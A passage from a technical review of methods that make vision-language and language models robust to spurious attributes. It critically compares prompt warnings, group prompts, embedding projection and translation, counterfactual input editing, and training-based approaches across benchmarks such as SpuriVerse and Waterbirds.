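A user who does not know the attribute can still warn the model that one might exist. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested such a warning on SpuriVerse, a benchmark built from real mistakes. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human annotators then looked for mistakes that a spurious feature could explain, such as calling the weather rainy because someone is holding an umbrella. For each candidate, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They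 kept the 124 questions for which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

They compared three prompts. In the first, they allowed the model to give only the letter of the answer. In the second, they asked it to think step by step. In the third, they warned it that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asked it to describe those features and then answer without using them. The table gives accuracy on the 124 original questions, on the generated images with the misleading feature, and on 1,240 ordinary questions from the same sources.

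| Model | Prompt | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer only | 16.13 | 42.90 | 80.48 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.00 | 48.39 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 41.94 | 58.06 | 78.55 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Answer only | 35.48 | 29.84 | 69.60 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Step by step | 33.06 | 38.23 | 70.48 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Warning | 50.00 | 52.50 | 69.35 |
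| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Answer only | 37.90 | 41.77 | 70.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Step by step | 37.90 | 48.79 | 74.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Warning | 51.61 | 56.94 | 72.18 |

The fairer comparison is with the step-by-step prompt, because the answer-only prompt doesn't let the model describe anything. The warning added 14 to 17 points on the original questions and 8 to 14 on the generated images. All three models improved on both sets, which makes this the clearest benefit from any instruction in this section.

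Yang and colleagues note that the best score on the original questions, 51.6%, is only 11 points above the 40.7% expected from guessing, and conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. But guessing is an odd baseline for questions selected because a strong model got them wrong. All 15 models in their main comparison, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, scored below 40.7%.

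Selecting questions whose obvious answer is always wrong also lets a model improve by doubting its first guess, whether or not it has found the misleading feature. A model that rejected its first guess on the ordinary questions would lose most of its accuracy there. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, the warning changed accuracy on those questions by +0.8, −1.1 and −2.5 points, so a general tendency to reject first guesses cannot explain much of the gain.

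The true drop in accuracy on ordinary questions may be somewhat larger. In their main results, Yang and colleagues report higher accuracies on these questions for what appears to be the same answer-only prompt: 82.7% for GPT-4o, 73.1% for Llama and 79.8% for Qwen. Against those figures, the warning lowers accuracy by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The two sets of results also differ for Llama on the generated images, with 42.6% in one and 29.8% in the other. Differences of this size between runs are as large as some of the effects, so the direction of the gains is more reliable than their exact size.

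The ordinary questions are also an incomplete test for harm because they are a random sample, and many may have no prominent misleading feature. A stricter test would use pictures in which the same feature helps identify the right answer, such as an umbrella in the rain. A model might do worse on these pictures after generating a promise to disregard the umbrella.

The warning doesn't identify the misleading feature, so the model has to find it before it can ignore it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much knowing the feature helps. Yang and colleagues had a description of the feature for each of the 124 questions, so they could have measured this by comparing the general warning with a prompt that names the feature.

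A similar general instruction had much less effect in another setting. Some methods improve CLIP-like classifiers by having a language model list visual attributes of each class. The list for "mountain bike" might contain wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) checked such lists by hand on four datasets and found that 6.06% of the attributes were spurious in the way that trees and a road are. They then added an instruction to focus on the class itself, such as the mountain bike.

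| Attribute list | Share of spurious attributes (%) | Accuracy on classes seen in training (%) | Accuracy on new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.06 | 75.53 | 66.07 |
| With the instruction | 5.76 | 75.58 | 66.33 |
| Spurious attributes removed by hand | – | 75.85 | 67.69 |

The instruction eliminated about one in twenty of the spurious attributes. Accuracy on new classes rose by 0.26 points, compared with 1.62 when people removed the attributes. The share of spurious attributes fell on all four datasets, so the effect is probably real, but it is very small. Accuracy on the familiar classes stayed the same, so there was no sign of harm.

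The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. The warning in SpuriVerse made the model look for misleading features in a particular image and describe them before answering. Tian and colleagues told the language model what to focus on but not what to leave out, and it had no image to look at. An instruction to omit backgrounds and surroundings would have been closer to naming the attribute and might have removed more of the trees and roads.

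### Taking the attribute out of the input

Two papers from late 2026 could have tested an instruction to ignore the attribute but used other baselines. They still show how well a model would do if it ignored the attribute completely.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked six language models to grade solutions to math problems. Each solution came with a comment from the user, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the main test, most of the comments were misleading, and 1,235 of the 1,300 correct solutions came with the comment calling them incorrect. Matton and colleagues measured how often a model gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the models scored 0.113, so they were largely repeating the user's opinion.

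When Matton and colleagues deleted the comment, the score rose to 0.619. A model that perfectly obeyed an instruction to ignore the comment should score about the same. In the grading prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning and final answer were right and did not mention the user's opinion. Adding one sentence telling the model to ignore that opinion would have tested whether it could ignore a named attribute when instructed to.

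They did test Out-of-Context prompting, which has the model rewrite the input. The model hides the opinion, inserts a randomly chosen one, and then grades the result. The final score is an average over three rounds. This method raised the result from 0.113 to 0.552. On a second task, telling attorneys from paralegals by their biographies with gender as the spurious attribute, the result rose only from 0.762 to 0.777. The user has to name the attribute here too, but the original opinion is hidden before grading, so the model doesn't have to discount it.

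In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied math problems with an irrelevant condition added. Unlike a background or an opinion, the condition does not point to any particular answer, but the model should still ignore it. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, adding the condition lowered average accuracy from 65.2% to 53.7%, so ignoring it completely would recover 11.4 points.

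Fu and colleagues edit the model's weights, but one of the methods they compare this with, Chain-of-Draft, is a prompt. It asks the model to keep each reasoning step very short and doesn't warn it about irrelevant information. Accuracy was 52.2% on the original problems and 51.0% on the altered ones. The gap was this small only because the model had become 13 points worse at the original problems, so the gap alone is a misleading measure of how well the prompt makes a model ignore distractions.

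Results in the same paper hint that models can represent a condition as irrelevant and still perform worse when it is added. Fu and colleagues compared each model's internal activations with and without the added condition, and listed the words that the difference most strongly promoted. For two of the five models, "unrelated" or its Chinese equivalent was among the top four words. One of these two models still scored 9 points lower with the added conditions. They caution that such word lists can be unreliable, but the pattern resembles Setlur and colleagues' result, in which models identified the attribute easily and relied on it anyway.

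Fu and colleagues also used a language model to judge which of two solutions made more use of the irrelevant condition. Such judges can favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed, rather than relying on an instruction to ignore the order.

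## The same knowledge used differently, and methods that are not given it

A user who knows that backgrounds mislead a classifier can do more with this than write it into the label prompts. The same knowledge can guide a change to the embeddings, an edit of the input or the training of a new classifier. Other methods never receive the attribute. Papers often list all of these in one table of scores, although they start from very different information:

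| Method | Attribute name | Attribute values | Class labels | Group labels | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompts | no | no | no | no | – |
| Ignore instruction | yes | no | no | no | – |
| Group prompts | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| Projection, attribute known | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| TIE* | yes | yes | no | no | unlabelled images |
| TIE | yes | yes | no | no | unlabelled images, true attribute value of each test image |
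| DAT* | yes | yes | for reference images | no | – |
| DAT | yes | yes | for reference images | for reference images | – |
| Counterfactual editing | yes | yes | no | no | an editing tool, unlabelled test texts |
| Prompting for Robustness | yes | yes | for training | none in training | – |
| Group DRO | yes | yes | for training | for training | – |
| RoboShot | no | no | no | no | answers from a language model |
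| SAGE | no | no | no | no | – |
| Contrastive adapters | no | no | for training | for validation | – |

The column for group labels needs careful reading because "no group labels" in a robustness paper may mean only that there were none in training. Zhang and Ré, for example, trained their contrastive adapters without group labels but needed them in the validation data to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy.

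### Removing the attribute from the embeddings

Let v be a vector of length one that points from land towards water, such as the scaled difference between the embeddings of "water background" and "land background". Projection removes this component from the image embedding u:

u′ = u − ⟨u, v⟩ v

If w_y is the embedding of the class prompt for y, the new score is

⟨u′, w_y⟩ = ⟨u, w_y⟩ − ⟨u, v⟩ ⟨v, w_y⟩.

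Here ⟨u, v⟩ measures how much water the picture shows, and ⟨v, w_y⟩ measures how much water the class name implies. Their product is the part of the score that came from the background. In the toy example of the landbird over water, removing an exact v leaves 0.3 landbird. The landbird text then scores 0.18 and the waterbird text −0.18, so the image is classified correctly.

One can also remove v from the class prompts and leave the images alone, which is the idea behind Orth-Cali, a method that Lu and colleagues include in their experiments. The resulting score, ⟨u, w_y − ⟨w_y, v⟩ v⟩, is the same expression as above. Their argument that changing only the texts risks a mismatch between texts and images therefore cannot be right for projection itself. Any difference in results must come from the choice of v or from further steps, such as rescaling the texts afterwards.

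The choice of v greatly affects accuracy. In a small experiment on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues supplied the attribute themselves. Removing the direction given by the plain words "land" and "water" raised worst-group accuracy only from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then had a language model list as many concepts related to each word as it could, and averaged the embeddings of each list. Using the direction from these averages raised worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, though average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%. They attribute the gain to averaging, which they say cancels out things the embedding of "land" also encodes because they tend to appear with land, such as sky and cattle. The user's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the 24-point difference in worst-group accuracy came from how that knowledge was turned into a vector.

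### Translating the images

Lu and colleagues shift the image embeddings instead of projecting them. Their method, TIE, has four steps:

1. Embed a text for each attribute value, such as "a photo with a water background", and scale it to length one. Call the result v_a.
2. Average ⟨u, v_a⟩ over all images with that background. Call the result λ_a.
3. Subtract λ_a v_a from every image with that background.
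4. Classify the shifted images with the ordinary class prompts.

The score of class y becomes

⟨u, w_y⟩ − λ_a ⟨v_a, w_y⟩.

TIE is much like projection, but its correction depends on the average amount of water in all water pictures instead of the amount in each one, so every water picture gets the same correction. With two classes, TIE sets one threshold between waterbirds and landbirds for pictures on water and another for pictures on land. It can't change which of two water pictures the model rates as more like a waterbird.

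This makes translation less powerful than projection when v is exact, but safer when it isn't. If v contains some "bird" as well as background, projection removes part of the bird from each picture, while translation only misplaces the thresholds slightly. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their theoretical comparison, where projection does better only if the direction is nearly perfect.

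The size of the effect is easy to work out in the data model from the theory section, in which the classifier puts weight 1 on the bird and r on the background. (This calculation is separate from the one by Lu and colleagues.) Suppose v contains α parts bird for each part background, both classes are equally common on each background, and the land text points exactly opposite to the water text. For moderate positive α, worst-group accuracy is

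projection: Φ((1 − α) / √(1 + α²))

translation: Φ([1 − α(1 − rα)/(1 + α²)] / √(1 + r²)).

With r = 0.5, the worst group starts at 67% without any correction.

| Bird content of v (α) | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 73% |

At α = 0.5, projection has lost its whole benefit and translation has kept almost half.

Translation requires knowing the background of each image, and it moves an image in the wrong direction if the background is misidentified. In the same model with an exact v, a waterbird on land that is misidentified as being on water has only a 50% chance of being classified correctly, which is worse than with no correction. TIE avoids this by using the true background of every test image, which a user would rarely have. The practical version, TIE*, uses CLIP to infer the background.

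The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from Lu and colleagues, together with the density-aware method (DAT) discussed below.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompts | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Group prompts | 43.5 | 10.4 | 49.8 |
| Orth-Cali | 55.0 | 58.6 | 64.8 |
| TIE* | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 |
| TIE | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| DAT* | 64.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 |
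| DAT | 75.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 |

TIE* scores 10 to 19 points lower than TIE because it has to infer the background. With ViT-L/14, TIE classifies at least 78.8% of every group correctly. TIE* should give the same answer wherever it infers the right background, as long as the averages λ_a stay about the same. But it classifies only 61.6% of its worst group correctly, so it must have inferred the wrong background for at least 17% of that group. Setlur and colleagues used the same architecture with the prompts "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest", and measured error rates below 10% in every group when recognizing the background. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter for recognizing the attribute too.

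Lu and colleagues tested how many labels would fix this. They trained a small network to recognize the background from 100 to 1,000 labelled images and used its predictions for ViT-B/32. Worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy, and with 1,000 labels it nearly matched TIE's. On CelebA, the inferred and true values gave almost the same results for two of the three models, presumably because CLIP recognizes gender more reliably.

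They also used ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which colored patches often appear next to benign lesions. A model that relies on the patches could overlook a cancer. Group prompts cut worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 12.1%, while TIE* raised it to 61.1%. Both methods use information about the patches and neither uses class labels, so the 49-point difference comes from how they use that information.

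### Comparing images with labelled neighbours

DAT, the density-aware translation of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, does not move any embeddings despite its name. It starts from the group-prompt scores s(y, z) and divides each by a measure of how unusual the image would be as a member of that group:

adjusted score = s(y, z) / D(y, z)^λ

To compute D, the method keeps a small set of reference images for each group. It finds an image's k nearest neighbours in the set and compares the image's distance to its k-th neighbour with each neighbour's distance to its own k-th neighbour. The average ratio is around 1 for an image that fits the group and larger for an outlier. A landbird on water may score high on "a waterbird on water", but it should lie some distance from that group's reference images, which lowers its score.

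On Waterbirds, DAT reaches 83.3% with the same ViT-L/14 model that reaches 10.4% with group prompts alone. But the exponent λ is 10 there, which gives the reference images a very large influence. In the earlier example, a wrong prompt scored 0.28 and others scored between 0.25 and 0.27, so the largest difference was 12%. A difference of just over 1% in D is enough to cancel that, since 1.0114 to the tenth power is about 1.12. With this setting, DAT probably works more like a nearest-neighbour classifier than a correction to the prompts.

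DAT's reference images have class labels, which matters because none of the competing methods in the main comparison receives any. On Waterbirds, DAT uses 56 reference images per group, or 224 in total, including all 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. On CelebA it uses 512, and on FMoW it could use up to 15,500, at 50 for each of 310 groups. DAT* infers the attribute but still needs the class of each reference image. The main results omit an obvious baseline, an ordinary classifier trained on the same reference images.

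The other rows in these results closely match those from Lu and colleagues, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about the older methods. The ResNet-50 results also contain three apparent copying errors. RoboShot is listed with a worst-group accuracy of 69.60% and an average of 96.05%, but Lu and colleagues report 26.61% and 69.06%, and the printed gap of 42.45 points matches only their figures. Orth-Cali's 64.80% appears as 60.84%, and the 39.09% for the averaged group prompts of Trager and colleagues appears as 39.90%.

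### Editing the attribute in the input

If the attribute can be changed in the input itself, no vector for it is necessary. Matton and colleagues do this for language models with a family of methods called counterfactual test-time augmentation. For each possible attribute value s, an editor produces a version x_s of the text that has this value and is otherwise unchanged. The model classifies every version, and the method averages the results:

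f(x) = Σ_s w_s M(x_s)

M(x_s) is the model's probability for class 1, and the weights w_s add up to one. When the task is grading math solutions, the three values are user comments saying that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the user is unsure. The method runs the model on all three versions whichever comment was there originally, so the original comment cannot affect the result if the weights are fixed. PerceptionCLIP's weighted sum has a similar form but varies the attribute in the label text.

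The theory assumes that the attribute and the relevant content are independent once the class is known. Let f*(x) be the best possible prediction from the relevant content alone. Then

log-odds of M(x_s) = log-odds of f*(x) + log [P(s | class 1) / P(s | class 0)].

The last term is the same for every text, so changing the attribute shifts all log-odds by the same amount. Averaging the predictions over attribute values with any fixed weights therefore ranks the texts in the same order as f*. But the probabilities themselves can be quite wrong. Suppose there are two attribute values and each goes with its usual class 95% of the time, so the shift is ±2.94. If f*(x) is 0.9, the predictions under the two values are 0.99 and 0.32, and their equal-weight average is 0.66.

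Matton and colleagues prove that the right weight for each attribute value is its probability given the relevant content in the training data. One can estimate these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if those text probabilities and the model's classifications reflect the same training data, so they run three checks on unlabelled test texts and use equal weights if any check fails.

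They fine-tuned six language models on data in which the attribute usually went with one class, then reversed this pairing at test time. The table gives the probability that a model ranks an example of class 1 above one of class 0, where guessing would give 0.5. "All tokens" means fine-tuning covered the input text as well as the label.

| Task and fine-tuning | No editing | Equal weights | Weights from likelihoods | Balanced training data |
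|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all tokens | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Math, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 |

On the occupation task, editing with the better set of weights matches or nearly matches a model trained on balanced data, and the user needs neither labels nor access to the model's weights. This is strong evidence that knowing the attribute and its values can be enough.

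The method depends on a clean edit. In the math task, the edit replaces one sentence. In the occupation task, Claude Opus, a strong language model, changed the gender in each biography. Replacing a lake behind a bird would be harder, since an image editor might also alter the bird's outline or reflection. The scores measure ranking, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

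### Predicting the attribute and then training

Setlur and colleagues use the attribute to divide training data into groups. Their method, Prompting for Robustness, starts from examples with class labels but no group labels. A pretrained model predicts each example's attribute from a text description, such as "Bird in front of water". Examples with the same class label and predicted attribute form a group. Group DRO then trains a linear classifier on fixed embeddings to minimize its loss on the worst-performing group.

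The table gives worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training uses the class labels alone. JTT also uses only class labels in training, but it trains twice and gives the first model's mistakes more weight the second time. The last column shows results for group DRO, which uses human annotations of the attribute.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Prompting for Robustness | Group DRO, human labels |
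|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.71 | 85.86 | 91.05 | 93.23 |
| CelebA | 54.84 | 82.49 | 88.05 | 90.79 |
| CivilComments | 61.35 | 72.73 | 77.83 | 80.21 |
| MNLI | 67.30 | 72.75 | 81.28 | 81.54 |

Replacing the human annotations with predictions lowers the score by 0.3 to 2.7 points. The comparison with ordinary training better shows the value of knowing the attribute, because both methods have the same class labels. Adding a description of the attribute and a training method that uses it raises the score by 14 to 33 points. The gain over JTT, which infers the difficult examples from its own errors, is 5 to 9 points.

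When Setlur and colleagues put the same knowledge into the label prompts on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.4%, slightly lower than with class prompts. The words "in front of water" helped a lot when used to sort the training data, but not as part of an answer. Their method needs a labelled training set, which a zero-shot user does not have. Setlur and colleagues do not state whether they used group labels to choose their settings. A contrastive fine-tuning method in the same comparison nearly matched their method on both image datasets, with 90.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA.

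It is a little surprising that predicted groups work so well, because small groups are sensitive to errors. CLIP's average error on the background is 3.7%. If this rate held for the 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, about 39 of them would be wrongly added to the predicted group of waterbirds on land, alongside the 56 or so that belong there. About 40% of that group would be wrong, but the rest would be true waterbirds on land, which make up only 5% of all waterbirds in the training set. This is apparently enough for group DRO. The paper also has a theorem that bounds the worst-group error by the average error on the attribute plus a term that shrinks with more data. The proof does not address the problem of small groups, because it substitutes the average error for the error within each group.

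Setlur and colleagues also tried the method where no human annotations existed. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, annotated 2,400 chest X-rays for the presence of a drain. Worst-group accuracy was 51.8% with ordinary training, 60.2% with the best competing method and 68.6% with Prompting for Robustness. But GPT-4V's annotations also defined the test groups, so mistakes in them would affect both training and evaluation.

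When 128 labelled examples were simply added to the prompt, language models improved on average, but their worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MNLI.

### Asking a language model what might mislead the classifier

Adila and colleagues' RoboShot also uses projection, but it gets the spurious differences between the classes from a language model. These come as pairs of descriptions, such as "water background" and "land background", and RoboShot subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other to get a vector. It then converts the vectors into a set of perpendicular directions and removes each direction from the image embedding.

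It then asks for the true differences between the classes, such as "short beak" and "long beak". For these, it adds the component ⟨u, v⟩ v a second time instead of subtracting it, which doubles the helpful part. In the toy example, the method still works when the vectors are somewhat inaccurate. Removing the component along 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird from the landbird over water leaves −0.02 water + 0.22 landbird, and the landbird text now scores higher, 0.14 to −0.14. Then adding the component along 0.1 water + 0.9 landbird gives about 0.43 landbird and almost no water.

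On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% with class prompts to 54.4% for ViT-B/32, and from 27.3% to 45.2% for ViT-L/14. When Adila and colleagues ran its two steps separately on ViT-B/32, most of the gain came from removing the supposed spurious directions, which reached 50.4%, while amplifying the helpful ones reached 30.2%. On PACS with ViT-L/14, removal left the score at 79.8% and amplification raised it to 83.8%, close to the full method's 83.9%, so that improvement apparently had nothing to do with finding a spurious attribute. RoboShot also receives class descriptions that group prompts lack, so even if it outperforms them, better handling of the attribute may not be the reason.

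The language model's answers replace the user's knowledge, and the results depend heavily on them. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32 with four language models.

| Dataset | Class prompts | ChatGPT | LLaMA | GPT-2 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 | 54.4 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 32.4 |
| CelebA | 72.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 74.1 | 68.2 |
| PACS | 82.1 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
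| VLCS | 20.5 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 26.1 | 20.5 |

Adila and colleagues write that RoboShot still outperforms class prompts with the weaker language models. That is true on Waterbirds, but across all four datasets, RoboShot with the three weaker models beats class prompts in only six of twelve cases, with one tie. ChatGPT may also have had an unusual advantage on Waterbirds. The dataset dates from 2019 and is a standard example of a spurious correlation, so a question about "biased/spurious differences" between waterbirds and landbirds could lead ChatGPT to recall it. A new dataset with an obscure nuisance attribute would be a harder test.

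RoboShot can also remove too much. In ALIGN's text embeddings, the harmful and helpful vectors for Waterbirds are hard to tell apart, so removing one also damages the other. Worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0%, and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. In two of the text experiments, on CivilComments and HateXplain, Adila and colleagues built the harmful vectors from the datasets' own annotations of demographic groups, so those results belong with the methods that are given the attribute.

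### Learning from mistakes and choosing better wording

A classifier's mistakes can also substitute for knowledge of the attribute. If CLIP relies on the background, most of its errors on the training images will be in the mixed groups. Zhang and Ré use this pattern to train their contrastive adapters.

For each training image that zero-shot classification gets wrong, they collect images of the same class that it gets right, and images of other classes that are nearby in the embedding space. Training pulls the misclassified image towards the first group and pushes it away from the second. A waterbird on land should then move towards waterbirds on water and away from landbirds on land. A separate loss keeps the images close to their class prompts and gives the misclassified images as much weight as the others. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they made the initial guesses by clustering the embeddings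 instead of using prompts, and again relied on worst-group validation accuracy to make that choice.

Contrastive adapters reached 83.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with ViT-L/14, while training about 1% as many parameters as a full ResNet-50 has. Adapters with ordinary training reached 60.8% and 78.4%. The difference was larger on CelebA, where contrastive adapters reached 90.0% and 84.6% and ordinary training reached 36.1% and 36.7%. With only 100 labeled training images from Waterbirds, one of them from the smallest group, contrastive adapters still raised worst-group accuracy 20.8 points above the zero-shot result.

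The method helps less when the groups are subclasses of similar size, as one would expect, because it was built to correct an imbalance. On Living-17, the animal dataset from BREEDS, ordinary adapters outperformed it by 8.7 and 2.7 points on the two models.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, the 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, also trains on class labels and infers the groups. It first removes the class directions from the image embeddings, so that a classifier trained on the rest has to rely on other features such as the background. That classifier's errors then better indicate which images belong to the mixed groups. *SAGE* needs no labels or training. It compares many templates for the class prompts and keeps those that separate the classes most clearly. Changing the template can matter more than naming the attribute, so *SAGE* would be a useful baseline for group prompts. Users could also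 apply its selection to the group prompts.

### What a win over group prompts proves

RoboShot outperforms group prompts in ten of the twelve comparisons by Adila and colleagues, and it averages 12.8 points higher across all twelve. Group prompts score higher on PACS with ViT-L/14 (86.6% to 83.9%) and on CelebA with AltCLIP (79.0% to 77.2%).

In six of the ten wins, however, the group prompts had scored below the plain class prompts. A user who simply left out the attribute would have beaten them too. A better baseline is whichever of the two kinds of prompt does better, shown here in parentheses after RoboShot's worst-group accuracy:

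| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 54.4 (group, 43.5) | 80.5 (group, 74.9) | 86.3 (group, 82.7) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.2 (class, 27.3) | 82.6 (class, 74.3) | 83.9 (group, 86.6) |
| ALIGN | 41.0 (class, 50.3) | 83.4 (class, 77.2) | 73.8 (class, 77.1) |
| AltCLIP | 54.8 (class, 35.8) | 77.2 (class, 79.7) | 89.5 (group, 85.4) |

RoboShot now wins eight of twelve comparisons, and its average lead shrinks to 4.8 points. This baseline is slightly too strong, because choosing between the prompts would require some labelled validation data. Still, it shows that much of the original lead came from the poor performance of the group prompts.

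The stricter comparison still needs a method that makes strong use of the same knowledge. TIE* is a reasonable candidate because it receives the same attribute values as group prompts and needs only a collection of images, without labels. Lu and colleagues compare TIE*, group prompts and RoboShot in nine combinations of model and dataset. TIE* beats group prompts in eight and RoboShot in eight, with a median lead over RoboShot of 7.5 points. In these experiments, knowing the attribute's name therefore helped even without labels. The lead is only a rough estimate of how much it helped, because TIE*'s translation and RoboShot's projection differ in other ways and might give different results with the same information.

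Contrastive adapters beat group prompts by 28 points on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and by 60 with ViT-L/14, but we can learn almost nothing about the attribute from these gaps because the adapters train on 4,795 class labels that group prompts do not have. A fairer comparison for the adapters is Prompting for Robustness, which also trains on class labels. Setlur and colleagues report that it beats the adapters by 91.1% to 86.9% on Waterbirds and by 88.1% to 84.6% on CelebA. The adapter scores are identical to those Zhang and Ré published for ViT-L/14, so the two methods may have been tuned differently, which could explain part of the lead of about 4 points.

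## What must be known before the prompt can be written

In most comparisons so far, the spurious attribute was already known. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds themselves, and CelebA came with a label for gender. A user with a new dataset has neither advantage. Writing group prompts depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail. The user must know that the attribute exists, have words for it, and list any other attributes that mislead the model. The model must then recognize the attribute, and the attribute should have no real bearing on the class.

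### Someone must know that the attribute exists

Adila and colleagues ran group prompts on only three of their five image datasets, because these prompts required annotations of the spurious attribute. This excluded VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, and CXR14, a set of chest X-rays in which the task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For CXR14, the only groups they list are the two classes, so there was no second attribute to put into a prompt. With class prompts, BiomedCLIP scored 55.3% on average and 28.9% on the worse class. Something was clearly wrong, but a reader can't tell what it was from these figures.

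But a user can know about a spurious attribute without having annotations for it. To write "a collapsed lung with a chest drain", a user only has to suspect that drains matter. Setlur and colleagues cite work from 2020 that had already described this problem. Adila and colleagues could therefore have written group prompts for CXR14 and scored them by class, as they did with their other methods. Annotations are needed only to measure accuracy with and without a drain.

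### The attribute must have a name

VLCS fails for a different reason. Its groups are the four older datasets that supplied the photographs: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007. The source of each photograph is known, and the differences between sources matter, since CLIP with ViT-L/14 averages 72.6% but gets only 4.2% on the worst group. But "a photo of a dog from SUN09" probably gives a text encoder very little information about the source. PACS also mixes several kinds of picture, but they have ordinary names, such as "sketch" and "cartoon", so Adila and colleagues could run the baseline.

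Zhang and Ré had the same difficulty with CIFAR-10.02, which combines two datasets of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, so that the airplane class, for example, contains airplanes from both. With ResNet-50, class prompts reached 69.9% average accuracy and 39.1% worst-group accuracy. They marked group prompts as "N/A" for this dataset. When they trained an ordinary adapter on the class labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.8%. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to classify most of the worst group, and the adapter could use it without a description of how the two sources differ.

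Other attributes can be named, but the name changes from picture to picture. Yang and colleagues sorted the 124 spurious correlations in SpuriVerse into categories. The largest, "visual predominance", made up 37.1% and covers cases where the model answers according to whatever stands out most. In one example, a person sits in a corner while someone else jumps in the middle of the picture. A user could describe the problem in general terms, but no fixed phrase would name the misleading object in every picture.

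### The list must be complete

With several attributes, a full list needs a prompt for every combination. Sarridis and colleagues give the number of groups as

K = |Y| × |A₁| × … × |A_M|,

where |Y| is the number of classes and |A₁| to |A_M| are the numbers of values that the M attributes can take. For two classes and attributes with two values each, the count grows as follows:

| Number of attributes | Prompts for every combination | Prompts that each name one attribute |
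|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| 2 (as in UrbanCars) | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 × 2⁵ = 64 | 20 |

Embedding 64 texts takes almost no time, but each additional prompt is another chance for a text with a large fixed offset to score highest on pictures it does not describe. Prompts that combine five attributes are also long and unlike most captions. On FMoW, where the list had 310 prompts, accuracy fell by about half.

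The last column shows a shorter list of prompts, each naming only one attribute. If text embeddings were exactly additive, this list would give the same answers as the full one, because every class would still get the same set of additions. Real embeddings are only roughly additive, and the shorter list has no text for a country car with both an urban background and an urban object. UrbanCars would be a good dataset for comparing the two lists.

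A list of spurious attributes is hard to check for completeness, even on a familiar dataset. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked people without machine-learning expertise to look at the mistakes of a CelebA classifier. Besides the known problem with gender, the participants noticed that models consistently misclassified "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, which a list that names only men and women does not address.

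### The model must recognize the attribute

CLIP usually recognizes the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but as the results for TIE* suggested, this depends on the wording.

The Clarify system includes a check that would also suit group prompts. When a user types a phrase, the system computes its CLIP similarity to each validation image and separates the images that match from those that don't. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier that confuses squares with ovals because it relies on color. If "red" does not pick out the red squares, the user can try "red square" or "crimson". Users need to look at some images to check a phrase this way, but they don't need group labels.

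### The attribute must really be irrelevant

By the definition of the task, the background is not evidence of what kind of bird is in front of it. Many other attributes that mislead models are partly related to the class. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, studied models that grade learners' spoken English. On their evaluation set, the number of words in an answer had a rank correlation of 0.659 with the human score, presumably because better speakers tend to say more. A model that ignored length completely would therefore lose evidence about the score.

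Too much reliance on length is also a problem, because learners can exploit it. Gao and colleagues cite an essay-scoring system that gave its highest score to a submission that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. Human readers gave it the lowest score. They therefore define a shortcut by comparison with human scores. With ŷ for the model's scores, y for the human scores, z for the word count and ρ for rank correlation, a shortcut exists when

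ρ(ŷ, z) is much larger than ρ(y, z).

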